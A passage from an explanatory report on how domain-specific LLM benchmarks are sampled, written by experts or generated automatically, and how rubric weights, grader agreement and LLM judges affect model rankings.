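The broad order of the models barely changes across the four sampling methods. Random sampling and the Chatbot Arena mix show one of the larger differences, yet their rankings have a correlation of about 0.98. But the top two models swap places under the Chatbot Arena mix, and three models take third place across the four methods. In Korean, Qwen3-Next-80B leads under all four.

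The subject scores explain the swap at the top. Qwen3-30B beats Qwen3-Next-80B by 9.6 points in technology and trails it by an average of 3.2 points in the other five groups. If *t* is technology's share of the test and the other groups split the rest equally, Qwen3-30B's lead is

9.6*t* − 3.2(1 − *t*) = 12.8*t* − 3.2.

The models tie when *t* is 25%. Stratified sampling gives technology one sixth of the items, so Qwen3-Next-80B leads.

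The 9.6-point lead comes almost entirely from one of the 16 technology subjects, artificial intelligence, where Qwen3-30B scored 87.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B 51.8%. In most of the others, including coding and electrical engineering, the two models are within 5 points of each other. In artificial intelligence, Gemma-3-4B also beat the larger Gemma-3-12B by 17.6 points, which suggests that these items measure something other than knowledge of the subject. A user who saw only the totals would conclude that Qwen3-30B suits a more technical mix of questions, without knowing that the evidence comes from one subject with questionable scores.

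Averaging over 100 sets also makes the ranking look more stable than it would be for someone who builds only one. If two models' results differ on a quarter of the items, the standard error of the gap between their scores on a 1,000-item set is 1.6 points. Qwen3-Next-80B, which leads by 0.8 points under random sampling, would then trail in about three sets out of ten.

### Choosing a model for a legal chatbot

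The researchers then built test sets for five imagined products. For a legal chatbot, they averaged each model's scores, with equal weight, on three sets of English items: those about law, those that require reasoning, and those that ask for a long answer. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%, although Qwen3-Next-80B leads on the whole pool.

The three sets are separate, so a reasoning item can be about algebra and a long answer can be about anything. Only a third of the score has to do with law. On the law items alone, Qwen3-30B is fifth:

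| Model | Law items | Reasoning items | Legal chatbot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 67.7% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 66.8% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 64.1% | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.8% | 74.4% | 70.7% |

Qwen3-30B ranks first because of its 6.2-point lead in general reasoning. If the law and reasoning columns cover the same items as the chatbot score, the two leading models must have scored almost equally on long answers. Qwen3-Next-80B would then regain first place once law counted for about half of the total and the other two sets split the rest equally.

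The 0.9-point gap may also be due to chance. With 1,000 items in each set and the same rate of disagreement as before, its margin of error would be about 1.8 points. The gaps in the other four cases are similarly small.

| Product | Leader | Runner-up | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chatbot | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.9 |
| Guide to Korean traditional arts | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-32B | 0.1 |
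| Science and technology knowledge | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-30B | 1.4 |
| Mathematics tutor for Korean students | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-32B | 0.1 |
| Counselling in Korea | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.6 |

A user who always chose Qwen3-Next-80B, whatever the mix of questions in the test, would lose at most 0.9 points. A tailored test matters more to someone who can't run the best all-round model, or who would otherwise choose a model because it ranked first in another field. For example, Qwen3-30B ranks first as a legal chatbot but sixth as a guide to Korean arts, where it is 5.7 points behind the leader.

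The arts test has a similar problem to the legal one. It selects Korean-language items labelled architecture, sculpture or painting but doesn't require the "Local" label, so a question about modern building design could count towards a model's score for knowledge of traditional art.

### Building a test set to a stated profile

A better legal test would keep only items that are about law and require both reasoning and a long answer. Far fewer items would meet all three conditions, and the test might be too small to distinguish between the models. Anyone who selects test items by several criteria faces this trade-off between relevance and size.

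On the BenchHub website, users can see the composition of the pool, filter it by label and inspect sample items. They can also write a sentence describing what they need, such as an assistant for Korean mathematics lessons, and GPT-4 translates the description into labels. The website doesn't yet let users set the proportions of the mix, so they have to do that after downloading the items.

The profile then becomes a set of weights. For the mathematics tutor, the weights were 60% for mathematics and statistics, 10% for education and 30% for items specific to Korea. If a part of the test has weight *w*, accuracy *p* and *n* items, the score is the sum of *wp* over all parts, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

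Suppose a model answers half of the items in each part correctly. With 400 items divided in proportion to the weights (240, 40 and 120), the standard error of its overall score is 2.5 points. If the pool had only 50 suitable mathematics items and the user reached 400 by taking 175 from each of the other parts, the standard error would rise to 4.4 points, because extra items in the parts with less weight do little to reduce it.

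Users also have to remove duplicates, because benchmark builders copy from one another. The English pool has 285 pairs of nearly identical items from different benchmarks, including about 100 that appear in both GSM8K and ToolQA, a tool-use benchmark. BenchHub's software can avoid most of these duplicates. It places each question on a map where similar questions lie close together, then samples evenly across the map. In a test with 60 duplicates planted among 7,715 mathematics items, samples drawn this way had at most one duplicate, while random samples of more than 1,250 items often had over five.

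The weights should be fixed before anyone sees the scores. The researchers warn that people could otherwise adjust a custom set until their preferred model wins. The gaps between the top models are a point or less, so a small adjustment would be enough.

### Old items and missing fields

BenchHub's items come from public benchmarks, so models may have already trained on them. To measure the effect of this contamination, the researchers trained one copy of OLMoE, a small open model, on part of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. That copy scored 84% on MATH and ranked first of five models. On a BenchHub set that combined nine mathematics benchmarks, it scored 22% and ranked fourth, but it still scored 6 points higher than a copy trained on legitimate practice problems.

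Mixing sources therefore dilutes contamination that is limited to one benchmark. It would help much less if a developer's training data included most of the nine benchmarks, or if nearly all the items in a field came from one source.

The ranking experiment included no closed models, and its best model answered 73.4% of a random sample correctly. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, and many of the source benchmarks, such as GSM8K and the original MMLU, are saturated. The experiment shows that changing a test set's composition can change the ranking of mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. It is an open question whether a BenchHub set could distinguish between the current leaders in law or economics. For accounting and finance, users can't select the items by subject.

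## How do experts write a new benchmark for their field?

BenchHub can only reorganise questions that already exist. If a field has no good tests, people who work in it need to write new ones. They choose the tasks, write the items, decide what counts as a good answer, and measure how well people do on the same test. LegalBench, HealthBench and GDPval take three different approaches.

*LegalBench* (2023) is a collection of short legal reasoning tasks. In one, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and decides whether it is hearsay. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the model replies to the last user message in a conversation about health, and an LLM judge checks the reply against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of assignments from 44 occupations. Each assignment calls for a finished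 piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, and professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

| | LegalBench | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Legal professionals | 262 physicians across 60 countries (rubrics) | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience |
| Size | 162 tasks, each with many questions | 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria | 1,320 assignments, 220 of them public |
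| Grading | Mostly an answer key | LLM judge with a rubric | Blind comparison by professionals |
| Agreement between graders | Rarely an issue with short answers | 55–75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the judge | 71% among professionals, 66% between professionals and an automated grader |
| Left out | Legal research, long drafting, dealing with clients | Physical examination and the rest of the consultation | Manual work, confidential data, proprietary software, working with other people |

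### Choosing the tasks

All three benchmarks start from tasks, because a textbook's table of contents is a poor guide to practitioners' daily work. LegalBench's 2022 prototype had 44 tasks in four areas of law, organised with IRAC, a framework that splits a legal argument into issue, rule, application and conclusion. This lets researchers see whether a model fails to find the right rule or fails to apply it. Lawyers contributed tasks they considered useful or interesting, so the mix depends on who took part and may not match how often lawyers do each kind of work.

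GDPval chose its occupations more systematically. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and looked within each for the occupations that earn the most in total wages. They kept only occupations whose work is mostly digital. To identify these, they used GPT-4o to classify every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, as digital or non-digital. Digital tasks had to make up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

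Wages are a reasonable measure of economic importance, but every occupation then received 30 assignments regardless of its size, so an average over all assignments gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. Coverage within occupations is also thin, since the 220 public assignments involve only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks.

HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven kinds of situation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, 9.6% of the conversations are about emergencies and 21.4% are about responding under uncertainty. These shares don't show how often such situations come up in practice.

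### Writing, reviewing and piloting the items

GDPval's writers needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. For each task, the writer supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and their own finished work. At least three people reviewed each task. One reviewer worked in the same occupation as the writer and checked that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided.

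Physicians wrote HealthBench's grading criteria, but models wrote most of its conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark. OpenAI says the conversations came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing by people, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations are meant to be realistic, but they are not a sample of what patients ask.

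Even rubrics written by physicians contain mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric took off 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and took off 10 for the same advice, apparently because nobody had reconciled criteria from different physicians. A reviewer who checks one criterion at a time can easily miss this contradiction.

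Medical guidelines support most of the criteria. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) examines 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench for questions from clinicians. Of the 985 that concern medical content, guidelines support 881 and contradict 28. A language model matched the criteria to the guidelines, and the researchers estimate it made errors in up to 3% of cases.

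A pilot can show how long a rubric needs to be. In the pilot for ClinConsensus, most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria to cover the important points, so the physicians settled on 30 for every case. They also tried the cases on three models and dropped any case where the models' answers met more than half of the criteria.

Dropping easy cases delays saturation, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how models handle ordinary questions. The same applies to HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the benchmark overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5 and that about a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to make models fail.

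### How weights decide which answer wins

Each HealthBench criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer includes and negative points if it describes a mistake. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin because of the needles. The table applies the example rubric from Inspect Evals to two hypothetical answers. Answer A covers everything but includes a fabricated clinical detail, while Answer B is accurate but doesn't address her fear.

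| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about the dose | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 possible | 14 (64%) | 16 (73%) |

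B wins, but if the penalty for making things up were 4 points instead of 8, A would win with 18 points, or 82%. The two answers differ on only two criteria, so A wins whenever addressing the fear of needles is worth more than the penalty for the invented detail. Medical knowledge alone can't settle which should carry more weight, because that also depends on how much harm the invented detail could do and how much a frightened patient needs reassurance. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the way HealthBench's writers set such weights without a transparent rationale.

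Zheng and colleagues give every criterion equal weight. If the two negative criteria above were reworded as "makes nothing up" and "keeps the explanation simple", and each was worth one point like the rest, A and B would both meet five of six criteria and tie. Equal weighting is still a choice about how much each criterion matters, and here it counts an invented medical fact as no worse than a missing word of comfort.

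ClinConsensus also sets a threshold to stop models from earning credit for scattered correct statements. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria scores zero. Meeting 10 earns one point, meeting 11 earns two, and so on up to 21 points for all 30. The researchers chose 10 because physicians' answers met 10.2 criteria on average.

Under this rule, models that meet the same total number of criteria can get very different scores. Suppose one model meets 20 criteria in one case and none in another, while a second model meets 10 in each. The first gets 11 of 42 points (26%) and the second gets 2 (5%), even though a hospital might well prefer the second.

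### How well graders agree

To check HealthBench's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade a sample of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 resulting judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree more often, about 35% of the time.

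Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked important information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

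GDPval's graders face a harder task, because they must weigh accuracy, presentation and usefulness in one overall choice. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which is closer to the experts' figure than to the 50% expected by chance. Other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. The comparisons may not have been fully blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

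LLM judges can agree with a physician panel's final grades more closely than individual physicians agree with one another. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge configurations with grades that physicians had settled after review. Agreement (F1, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between individual physicians. This doesn't show that the models grade better than physicians, because discussion had removed many mistakes and unusual interpretations from the settled grades, making them easier to match than one physician's first impressions.

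### Checking a grader with damaged answers

Human grades are expensive, and a judge that agrees with people on average may still miss certain errors. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes a way to test the judge without human grades. The test builder has a language model make answers worse by different amounts, then checks whether the judge's grades fall accordingly.

They tried this on clinical notes that models had written from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. A model produced three versions of each note (the examples here are invented):

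| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Only the wording | "Denies chest pain" becomes "reports no chest pain" |
| Slightly altered | Small details that leave the diagnosis and treatment reasonable | Blood pressure of 150/95 becomes 147/93 |
| Heavily altered | Facts that could change the patient's care | Blood pressure of 150/95 becomes 118/76, and the treatment changes |

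A good grader should give the reworded note the highest score and the heavily altered one the lowest. Dejl and Pearson measured this by correlating the scores with the expected order. Google's Gemma 3 27B, used as a judge with detailed instructions, reached 0.999, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.995, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reached 0.924. ROUGE-2, an older measure that counts the word pairs a note shares with a reference note, reached only 0.049. Rewording a note removes many shared word pairs, while changing a dose removes very few, so a harmless change can lower the ROUGE-2 score more than a dangerous one.

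Passing this check isn't enough to make a judge trustworthy, because comparing damaged versions of the same note can't show whether the judge favours its own style. In the same study, the Gemma judge gave its highest average scores to the two Gemma models, and the Qwen3 14B judge gave its highest to Qwen3 14B's notes. These models may have written the best notes, but the judges can't both be right about which was best. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed less well with experts about strong OpenAI models.

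The damage was also limited to changing facts rather than removing them. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, so a judge for that kind of test should also be tested on answers with an important warning removed.

Scores from different judges don't belong in the same ranking, because changing the judge can shift scores a great deal. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the judge and measured 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HealthBench's hardest conversations, compared with 2% in the original results, which used GPT-4.1. Other settings may have contributed to the gap, but the standard error was under 2 points, so it can't be due to chance.

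### Human scores and later results

Physicians who answered HealthBench's questions without AI scored 13%. Those with access to OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone (49%). HealthBench rewards answers that cover many points, and a busy physician may write two sentences, so a score of 13% doesn't mean that 87% of the physicians' advice was bad.

Patients may prefer a short answer. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), a study of a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, found that users, many with limited literacy, wanted brief next steps and warning signs. A human baseline is therefore most informative when people and models get the same instructions about length and purpose.

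On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 in April 2026, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 outside that product and 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The InclusionMed Collaboration published newer results in November in *InclusionMed* (2026). It dropped the original HealthBench from its medical tests because the scores no longer separated models well. GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench Professional ranged from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, took the top two places in all six named specialties, but ranked only fourth and fifth on InclusionMed's average of five tests. OpenAI's models may be better at this kind of question,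 or OpenAI may train them towards the same idea of a good answer that it built into the test.

Every comparison in GDPval includes a professional's work, which gives the benchmark a human baseline. In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. LegalBench no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

### Private items and margins of error

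Keeping some items private limits contamination but prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones. GDPval keeps 1,100 of its assignments private, but its published win rates come from the 220 public ones, which developers of newer models may have used in training. ClinConsensus publishes its 900 easiest cases and shares the rest with researchers who agree to restrictions. That lets outsiders inspect the method, although the easy cases may not reveal problems in the hard ones.

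The margin of error depends more on the number of separate tasks than on the number of criteria, because a model that misunderstands one case can fail a dozen criteria at once. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) has 184 criteria but only five clinical tasks, and it rightly draws no statistical conclusions about which model is best. Inspect Evals' results on 250 HealthBench conversations have standard errors of about 2 points, which would fall to about 0.4 points with all 5,000 conversations.

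GDPval's results for single occupations are much less certain. Each depends on five public assignments, with nine comparisons per assignment for each model. If the comparisons were all independent, the standard error of a 50% win rate would be about 7 points. If all nine comparisons of an assignment came out the same way, it would be 22 points. A GDPval ranking for lawyers or accountants alone would therefore be mostly noise, even though the benchmark covers the field and the kind of work a buyer cares about.

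### Cost, national practice and ageing

Expert time is the main expense. Each ClinConsensus case took physicians 8 to 16 hours to write, plus 2 to 4 hours of review, which comes to at least 34,000 hours for 2,500 cases. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at roughly RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 640 per case. That works out to less than RMB 50 an hour, so at least one of these estimates is probably very inaccurate.

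GDPval takes a lot of expert time to run as well as to build. Each comparison took an expert over an hour, and testing one model on the public assignments requires 1,980 comparisons.

Experts also write their own country's practice into a test. GDPval's occupations come from American economic data, and LegalBench is mostly about American law. InclusionMed could identify the country for 338 tasks in its five medical benchmarks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

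Translating a benchmark isn't enough to adapt it to another country. Hisada and colleagues used a model to translate a HealthBench conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric into Japanese. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, but the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. The answer scored 0.51 with that rubric and 0.84 with one that physicians had adapted for Japan.

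Across all 79 conversations, the translated and adapted versions ranked 18 models in a similar order (Kendall correlation of 0.82). A translated test may therefore be good enough to identify the strongest models in general but still mislead a Japanese hospital about which answers are safe.

Correct answers also change over time. Japan issued new guidelines for high blood pressure in 2025 and revised its catch-up vaccination policy for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, in the 2026 financial year. Under a rubric written before those changes, a model could lose marks for giving current advice. In law, a new statute or court ruling can also make an answer key outdated. *Beyond the Rubric* recommends attaching a region and a date to criteria that depend on such rules, so that maintainers know which to recheck when the rules change.

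## How are domain benchmarks generated automatically?

Expert-written tests take a lot of time and money, which is one reason researchers try to generate domain tests with software. Some methods take the questions and correct answers from documents that people wrote, while others have language models write them and even do the grading. The more a method relies on models, the more its results depend on what those models already know.

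### Cutting sentences from research papers

*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes software that turns a field's papers into a test in four steps, without using a language model to write the questions.

1. It collects recurring phrases from the papers' abstracts, removes generic words such as "framework", merges near-synonyms and keeps about 300 keywords, such as "reinforcement learning".
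2. It searches the full papers for sentences close in meaning to each keyword.
3. It lists the words that are typical of those sentences, leaving out any word that occurs with more than 80% of the keywords. For reinforcement learning, the list includes "policy", "rewards" and "replay".
4. It cuts each sentence just before one of the listed words. The first part becomes the prompt and the listed word becomes the target.

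One prompt is about making reinforcement learning more data-efficient and breaks off after "an Experience". The target is "Replay", because experience replay is a standard technique. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the target's rank is its place in the list from most to least probable. If "Replay" is third, its rank is 3. The researchers average the ranks after dropping the highest and lowest 20%, because a few targets can rank in the thousands. A low average suggests that the model has learned the field's vocabulary.

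To check the method, 281 prompts and targets were taken by hand from a deep learning textbook. Six small models were run on both this test and the automatically generated one, and their average ranks on the two had a correlation of 0.99. A third test, written by Claude Sonnet 4, had a correlation of 0.91 with the textbook test. With only six models, the 95% interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99.

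The textbook covers only artificial intelligence. In the other three fields, including economics and population biology, the researchers compared their test with one that Claude wrote from the software's keywords, so both tests would miss any topic missing from the keyword list. All of these tests also use the same format, and a model that completes legal phrases well may still be bad at analysing a contract.

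The method needs a model's full list of next-token probabilities, which companies selling closed models rarely provide. It is most useful for choosing an open-weight model to train further. Sharma and colleagues took their papers from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, so the models may have been trained on them. Users can avoid this by choosing papers newer than the models.

### Following the links in a clinical guideline

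*From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) turns the World Health Organization's handbook on childhood illness, 80 pages of flowcharts and checklists, into a graph that links 31 conditions to their symptoms, treatments, follow-up schedules and severity levels. A physician built the graph by hand because language models and PDF software missed much of the logic in the flowcharts, so only the question writing is automatic.

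To write a question, the software might start at the condition "very severe disease" and follow a link to one of its treatments, a first dose of injected antibiotics. It picks an age for the child, inserts the age and condition into one of four sentence templates, and adds three wrong options from the treatments for that age group. The software produced 432 questions from the graph. Judging by the counts by type, it apparently wrote one question for each of 314 links, plus a reversed version for each of the 118 links between a symptom and a condition.

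Lundin and colleagues guarantee complete coverage, meaning that every link in the graph gets a question. The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the handbook that the physician left out or couldn't express as a single link. It also doesn't cover skills the graph doesn't represent, such as examining a child or treating two illnesses at once.

The method also doesn't ensure that each question has only one right answer. The published rule for choosing wrong options removes only the stored answer from the pool. A condition has about four recommended treatments on average, so another correct treatment can end up among the "wrong" options. In one published example, a child has convulsions and the stored answer is "very severe disease", but another option is "severe pneumonia or very severe disease". The physician reviewed all 432 questions, but nobody else has checked the graph independently.

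In results from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 72.0% and o4-mini scored 71.0%, with margins of error of about 4 points. All three were better at naming a condition from a symptom (about 80%) than at choosing a treatment (64–69%). Scores also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The five models tested scored from 14% to 57% on one follow-up template and from 50% to 90% on one symptom template. No clinician took the test, so it's hard to say how much of the 28% error rate is due to gaps in knowledge and how much to ambiguous questions.

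The graph's main advantage is that when guidelines change, an expert can edit the affected links and the software can write new questions. With a hand-written test, someone has to find every outdated item.

### Covering a set of documents without repetition

Most fields have a large collection of documents rather than an orderly handbook. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Comp-Comp, short for comprehensiveness and compactness, a method for covering such a collection with few redundant questions.

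Comp-Comp maps texts by similarity, as BenchHub's sampling software does, and estimates how densely they fill each region of the map. It adds a new batch of documents only if the batch's density pattern has a correlation below 0.05 with that of the existing collection, so the batch has to fill different regions. It then writes a first set of questions, maps them too, and compares each topic's share of the text with its share of the questions. If the ratio of the two exceeds a cutoff, it writes more questions on that topic. For example, a topic that takes up 6% of the text but only 2% of the questions has a ratio of 3.

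Chen and colleagues used the method to build PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions about a single university. Templates turn staff and course records into questions with fixed answers, and Llama 3 8B writes open questions from department documents. The researchers also added questions from public forums and FAQs. Roughly 56% of the questions are about staff. Covering the available text evenly therefore doesn't produce the balance of topics a user would want, since a student probably asks more about courses than about professors' records.

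The evidence for compact benchmarks is weak. Cutting a pool of 24,591 questions to 424 left five models in the same order, but their scores on the full pool were widely spread, from 0.08 to 0.37, so a random 424 questions might have preserved the order too. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, the method cut 1,273 questions to 28, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 78.6%. The researchers count the increase as a success, but a higher score doesn't make a test better. The margin of error with 28 questions is also about 15 points, which is larger than the increase.

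PolyBench's scoring of open answers is a bigger problem for rankings. It uses BLEU, which measures word overlap with a stored answer, much as ROUGE-2 does. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 8B on BLEU, 0.29 to 0.19, but when five experts rated a sample of answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, Llama 3 8B scored higher, 3.70 to 3.12.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users make a test from their own documents. A language model reads the documents and writes questions, answers and supporting quotations, and software checks that the quotations appear in the source. People judged about 85% of the questions valid.

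McConnon reports in *AI's new benchmark rule* that the researchers recreated seven MMLU subjects for under $15. Eight older models, ranked by their average over all seven, came out in the same order as on the original questions. But across the 56 results, one for each model in each subject, the correlation was only 0.30. Some of the disagreement may come from difficulty, since a generated test that was much easier than the original in one subject would lower the correlation even if the models kept their order there. Still, someone choosing a model for one field needs the subject results to hold up, and the perfect rank correlation is only for the average. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, told McConnon that success on MMLU subjects doesn't mean the tool will work on other material.

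### Letting models write, answer and grade

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) builds a test without documents, starting from a one-line description of the task, such as a legal question that requires finding the relevant rule and applying it to the facts. A "teacher" model lists ways such questions can vary. For law, it listed five areas and three levels of complexity, which makes 15 combinations, so a 40-item test has at least two items for each. The teacher then writes a rubric and the questions. Candidate models answer them, and a panel of judge models grades each answer.

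The teacher model can combine features that don't belong together. When asked for a drug-interaction case with a pregnant patient, it described a pregnant woman taking oral contraceptives. Apartsin and Aperstein present this case as an example of a realistic item.

#### How CoEval weights items and judges

CoEval can take a plain average of the grades or use weights. The weighted score of model *m* is

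score(*m*) = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *s*(*m*, *i*, *j*).

Here *s*(*m*, *i*, *j*) is judge *j*'s grade, from 0 to 1, for the model's answer to item *i*. The item weight *d*ᵢ is proportional to the variance of the models' scores on that item, so an item on which all models score the same gets zero weight. The judge weight *w*ⱼ is proportional to the judge's average agreement with the panel. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

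High variance can also mean that an item is faulty. Suppose a test has nine sound items and one on which the judges mark down a correct answer:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each sound item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.6% each |
| Score on the faulty item | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Plain average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 | |
| Weighted score | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |

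The faulty item has nine times the variance of a sound one, so it gets half the total weight, and Model A drops from first place to last. Bad items are common enough for this to matter. *BenchBench* (2026), which compares models as test writers, left about 11% of 16,669 generated questions out of its core set.

#### What the 0.95 correlation covers

To test the weighting, Apartsin and Aperstein ranked thirteen models, from GPT-4o down to Llama 3.2 1B, on science questions with known answers. The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.88 for the plain average. This means that about 5 of the 78 pairs of models were in the wrong order with weighting, and about 9 with plain averaging.

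These questions came from public benchmarks, so the experiment tested the grading and the judges' weights but not CoEval's ability to write questions. Short factual answers are also much easier to grade than legal advice. On summaries and code, the panel's unweighted average correlated at only 0.24 with automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, and weighting the judges raised the correlation to 0.25. However, such measures are a poor standard.

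#### Three winners, and three judges from the same families

In the experiment most relevant to domain rankings, CoEval generated 25 items for each of four domains and ranked six models on them. The last column is based on the paper's list of judges for this panel: Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Clinical | Code | Legal | Mathematics | Judge from the same company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
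| Gemini Flash | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

Three models each led in at least one domain, and the average Kendall correlation between two domains' rankings was only 0.19. Gemini Flash ranked first overall but led only in law. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard would lead most users to choose the wrong model.

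However, the winning models come from the same three model families as the judges. The paper says that CoEval prevents judges from grading their own company's models, but it reports 1,800 grades, which is 100 items times six models times three judges. Every judge therefore graded every model, including those from its own company.

This doesn't prove the judges were biased. The three winners were probably the strongest candidates anyway, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last in two domains despite having an OpenAI judge. In three smaller case studies, Apartsin and Aperstein found no consistent sign that GPT-4o mini favoured itself. But those studies had no Claude or Gemini candidates, so they can't rule out favouritism by the other two judges.

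Sampling error can also affect the rankings. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 25 items, Gemini Flash always led in law, but GPT-4o mini led in code only 60% of the time. Resampling can't detect a judge's bias, because the same bias affects every sample.

A fairer version would use judges from companies with no model being tested. Dropping each judge's grades for its own company's models could introduce a new error. If the OpenAI judge grades every model higher than the other judges do, dropping its grades only for OpenAI's models would put those models at a disadvantage, so the researchers would first have to correct for differences in the judges' average grades.

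### Judges that share a mistake

CoEval's judge weighting relies on the judges making different mistakes. When the researchers added three broken judges to a panel of four, the weighting reduced the broken judges' influence to almost nothing. But when they combined five judges that shared the same error with four good ones, the five formed a majority that appeared reliable, so they received all the weight and the ranking was reversed.

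Research suggests that judges from different companies often make correlated mistakes, although Apartsin and Aperstein expect the mistakes to be largely independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, the panel carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, a panel of three like CoEval's would be equivalent to about 1.7.

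*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families didn't eliminate the shared errors. Such errors can distort a statistical test. In the paper's example, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. One side's lead was statistically significant when the researchers treated the 1,000 votes as independent (*z* = 2.03), but not when they counted each pair once (*z* = 1.52).

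Evaluators who check only the items that judges disagree on would miss these errors, so they also need people to grade some of the answers that all the judges agree on.

### Tests that favour their writers

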